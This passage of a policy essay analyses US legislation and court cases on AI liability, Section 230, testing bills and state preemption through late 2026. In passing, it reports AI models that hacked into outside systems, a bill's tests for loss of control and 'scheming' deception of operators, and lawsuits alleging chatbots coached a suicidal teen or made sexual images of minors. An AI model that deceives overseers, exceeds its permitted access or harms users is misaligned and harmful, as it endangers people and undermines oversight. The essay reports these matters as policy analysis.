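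If liability depends on whether a company was warned, companies would mainly be at risk when they ignore complaints. That rule would be easier for them to accept than the automatic liability that Thierer and Weissmann feared. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* likewise predicts that courts will ask whether a company was reckless in designing its model or failed to correct it after notice.

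But the Starbuck case also supports a better argument for immunity, which Thierer and Weissmann touched on when they wrote that Section 230 spares companies "the constant threat of onerous lawsuits". At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Adams therefore accepted, for now, the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Even if Google eventually wins, it must now go through discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. Google can afford that, but a small company might have to settle or withdraw its product.

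### Court rulings on Section 230 and AI

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. In the best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company behind the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit proceed, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The company had argued under the First Amendment that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech at all, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. She did not decide whether Section 230 applied.

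In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI responded in November that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. The court did not rule quickly on that argument. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 death cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists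 Raine among the coordinated cases.

In the clearest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense on 24 March 2026. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's AI tool had written parts of the fraudulent ads that drew them in. Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". On this reasoning, OpenAI would be an author of the text about Danza's allergy even though a user had asked for it. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the decision can be read as leaving little protection for anything new that a model writes.

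On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because Section 230 still covered those plaintiffs' complaint that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads written entirely by scammers. A law that followed the framework's wording and excluded all AI from that protection could reverse this result, but S. 1993 would not unless the algorithms used generative AI.

The investors in *Bouck* overcame Section 230 but still lost, a possibility that Thierer and Weissmann overlooked. In June, Seeborg accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law bars such suits under state law.

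*Bouck* is an early ruling by one trial judge about an advertising tool, and it does not bind other courts on chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) describes whether Section 230 covers generative AI products as an open question. It also notes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling in which the same California court held that a platform does not lose its protection by moderating content with generative AI. Under S. 1993, a platform in a case like *Ryan* would have only the good-faith provision left. A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI may test the law on images. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that its Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*.

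AI companies also have defenses that S. 1993 would not affect. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has also had to respond to a First Amendment defense. If courts rule that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, AEI expects most injury claims to fail, and Congress could not change that by amending Section 230.

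## What Congress did with the framework

Quartz (2023) reported in September that Blumenthal hoped to pass an AI law by the end of that year. But in the October survey published by the R Street Institute, Thierer predicted that broad AI regulation would have trouble getting through Congress in the near term.

He gave three reasons. AI covers so many subjects that lawmakers would need time to learn about them, and they could not even agree on a definition of the term. Many companies, trade associations, academics and advocacy groups also wanted a say, more than in most debates about technology. Finally, he thought talk of superintelligence at hearings had drawn attention to far-reaching plans, including the framework, and left less time for practical ones.

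Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had said that if lawmakers overreached they might "come up with goose eggs". Thierer agreed and advised Congress to pass narrow measures. He named 17 bills as examples of what might be achievable. He warned that if Congress passed nothing, the executive branch and the states would make AI policy without it. State legislators had already introduced 191 AI bills that year.

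### The attempt to pass S. 1993

On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass one piece of the framework, his and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill (S. 1993), by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had referred the bill in June.

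In his speech, Hawley argued that technology companies had already abused their legal protection, which he called a "subsidy from government", by censoring people on social media (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). Cruz had long attacked Section 230, so his objection surprised even opponents of the bill. In *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, Techdirt welcomed the result and granted that Cruz had made a few good points, but considered most of his reasoning misleading.

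Two days before Hawley's request, the R Street Institute (2023) signed a coalition letter to the Senate's two party leaders opposing S. 1993, which warned that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Tech Policy Press also mentions the letter in its entry on the bill. Cruz might well have objected even without the letter.

*A Misguided Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a National Review article by Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, described S. 1993 as part of the senators' larger framework. Ball feared the bill would leave AI companies selling only to government agencies, universities and a few large corporations. He also expected the idea to return soon.

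One senator's objection does not kill a bill, and it is weak evidence of how the other 99 would have voted. But S. 1993 expired without a vote when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. By then, neither Blumenthal nor Hawley had introduced a bill containing the whole framework.

### The small measures

Thierer was right that sweeping AI bills would stall in that Congress, though this was a fairly safe prediction because most bills fail in any Congress. His claim that narrow bills had a better chance was riskier, but none of the 17 bills he named became law under its own name between his survey and January 2025.

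One of the bills Thierer listed, the AI Training Act, was arguably law already. President Biden had signed an act of that name in October 2022, which provides AI training for federal procurement staff. Thierer may have meant a similar bill for federal managers, which two of the sponsors he listed had proposed since then. Congress also adopted a weaker version of another idea on his list. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have denied funds for any nuclear launch without meaningful human control. The defense act of December 2024 instead declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

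Thierer's warning about the executive branch came true within two weeks. On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This was closer to registration than to licensing. The administration also had agencies appoint chief AI officers and began piloting a shared computing resource for researchers, two things that bills on his list would have required. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

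The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is the best evidence for Thierer's advice, though it was not on his list. The act, whose lead sponsor was Cruz, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It put into law much of what the framework had proposed on explicit deepfakes.

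### The two bills of September 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. The bill defines these as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

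This supplies the definition that the 2023 text lacked, but it makes the threshold slow to change. The Center for AI Policy had wanted a threshold that the oversight body could adjust.

Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). No developer could release a covered system, even as open source, without meeting these duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million per day of violation. Under the bill's text, it also applies to a developer who refuses to take part and releases nothing, although Reason (2025) describes it as a fine for developers who deploy a system without complying.

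The department would run tests to assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, weaponization by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those sophisticated attackers might use. Each participating company would get a report on the risks found and the safety measures in place.

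Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would have to recommend licensing requirements, certification procedures and any new agency needed to run them. The department would separately develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

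| Part of the 2023 framework | What S. 2938 contains |
|---|---|
| Independent body that licenses general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Energy Department testing of models above a computing threshold, with recommendations on licensing to follow; nothing on high-risk uses as such |
| Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits; no Section 230 protection | Daily fines; no private right of action and no change to Section 230 |
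| Export controls and sanctions | No controls on transfers abroad; tests for weaponization by adversaries |
| Disclosure to users and researchers, and a public database of incidents | Disclosure to the department on request; classified testing and reports to developers and Congress |
| Human review, control of personal data and limits for children | No such rights; tests also cover erosion of civil liberties |

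Ball, who was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The bill's text only partly supports this description. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department requests. No clause makes release depend on the test results, so a company could receive an alarming report and still release its model the next day. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and few limits on what the department may request, so officials could probably delay a release by asking for more material.

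S. 2938 is therefore closer to mandatory registration and testing than to the licensing regime proposed in 2023. It also omits licenses for uses such as facial recognition, where Thierer's argument about expertise was strongest. He had told Congress in 2023 to study licensing and treat it as a last resort, and the senators now proposed to gather evidence before deciding whether to adopt it. But they would also have required companies to cooperate from the start or face heavy fines, which goes well beyond a study.

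On the same day, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a separate liability bill, the AI LEAD Act. The 2025 bill would treat AI systems as products and, unlike S. 1993, give plaintiffs a new federal claim. The federal government, state attorneys general and injured people could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. An unrelated 2023 bill of the same name, which appeared on Thierer's list, was about chief AI officers.

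The framework's call for limits on children's use of AI got further. By the spring of 2026, a Hawley bill restricting what chatbots may discuss with children had won a unanimous vote and was ahead of a rival bill from Cruz, according to the Miami Herald. Some senators had reservations, including Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, who said before the vote that he hoped to "fine-tune" the bill.

### Preemption of state laws

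States began regulating AI without waiting for Congress, as Thierer had predicted. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which neither the states nor the federal government would add new AI-specific rules. In May 2025 he testified to a House subcommittee in support of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans had put into their budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

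In 2023 he complained of a "patchwork" of state privacy laws and used the prospect of state action to urge Congress to pass something modest. His worry about the states had not changed, but he now wanted Congress to restrain them even if it had not yet passed a national AI law.

A Democratic senator who opposed the moratorium attacked this point in a floor speech on 3 June (Congressional Record, 2025). The senator argued that states had to be able to legislate when they saw harm. Congress could avoid a patchwork of state laws by passing a national one, the senator said, but Republicans had "no appetite" even to begin serious discussions. Thierer could answer that general consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply, but they would not help where a state had found a harm they missed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. In December,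 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot preempt them the way an act of Congress can.

Later proposals combined preemption with federal rules. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, released a discussion draft that would override some state laws. The draft would also end Section 230 protection altogether and require AI developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, a legal obligation known as a duty of care. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced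 AI.

These drafts were awkward for Thierer, who favored preemption. Lawmakers had almost unanimously rejected preemption without federal rules, so Congress was more likely to approve it as part of a broad AI law, the kind of bill he had advised them to set aside.

### The debate in fall 2026

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal used these events to press congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before it recessed until after the election, and Trump dismissed the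 idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

Senator John Kennedy was about to propose a "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators did not expect these proposals or Hawley's bill to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Meanwhile, a group of Senate negotiators was working on a broader compromise. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could also block the release of certain models, with the federal courts involved. If the government had to persuade a court to stop a release, the default would be closer to what Thierer prefers than under licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would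 let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. That day, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

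Hawley held a hearing on the hacking incidents the next day, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He compared AI agents to any other product and said that people who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Blumenthal again urged support for S. 2938. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China.

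One witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, partly supported both sides of the 2023 argument. Like Thierer, he thought the common law was flexible enough to deal with new technology, and he said the FTC's existing powers and state injury law could hold AI companies to account. But he also asked Congress to impose strict liability on developers, which doesn't require proof of fault. He added that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors sometimes have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders.

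By 1 October, Hawley had introduced another bill, with Connecticut's other senator, the Democrat Chris Murphy. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. That month, a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

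Thierer's three reasons explain only part of this deadlock. The breadth of the subject probably mattered, since the narrow bill on children and chatbots advanced while broader ones waited. But S. 2938 did not get a vote despite its clear definition and limited scope. There is also little sign that extreme proposals crowded out practical ones, and Solender observed that the warnings of catastrophe instead revived interest in several existing bills. Thierer's forecast did not mention the more direct obstacles, which were opposition from the president and the House leadership, the fear of falling behind China, and the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate.

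The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may weaken some of that opposition. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any such law will probably have to wait for the new Congress. If the current Congress doesn't pass S. 2938 and the other pending bills before 3 January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
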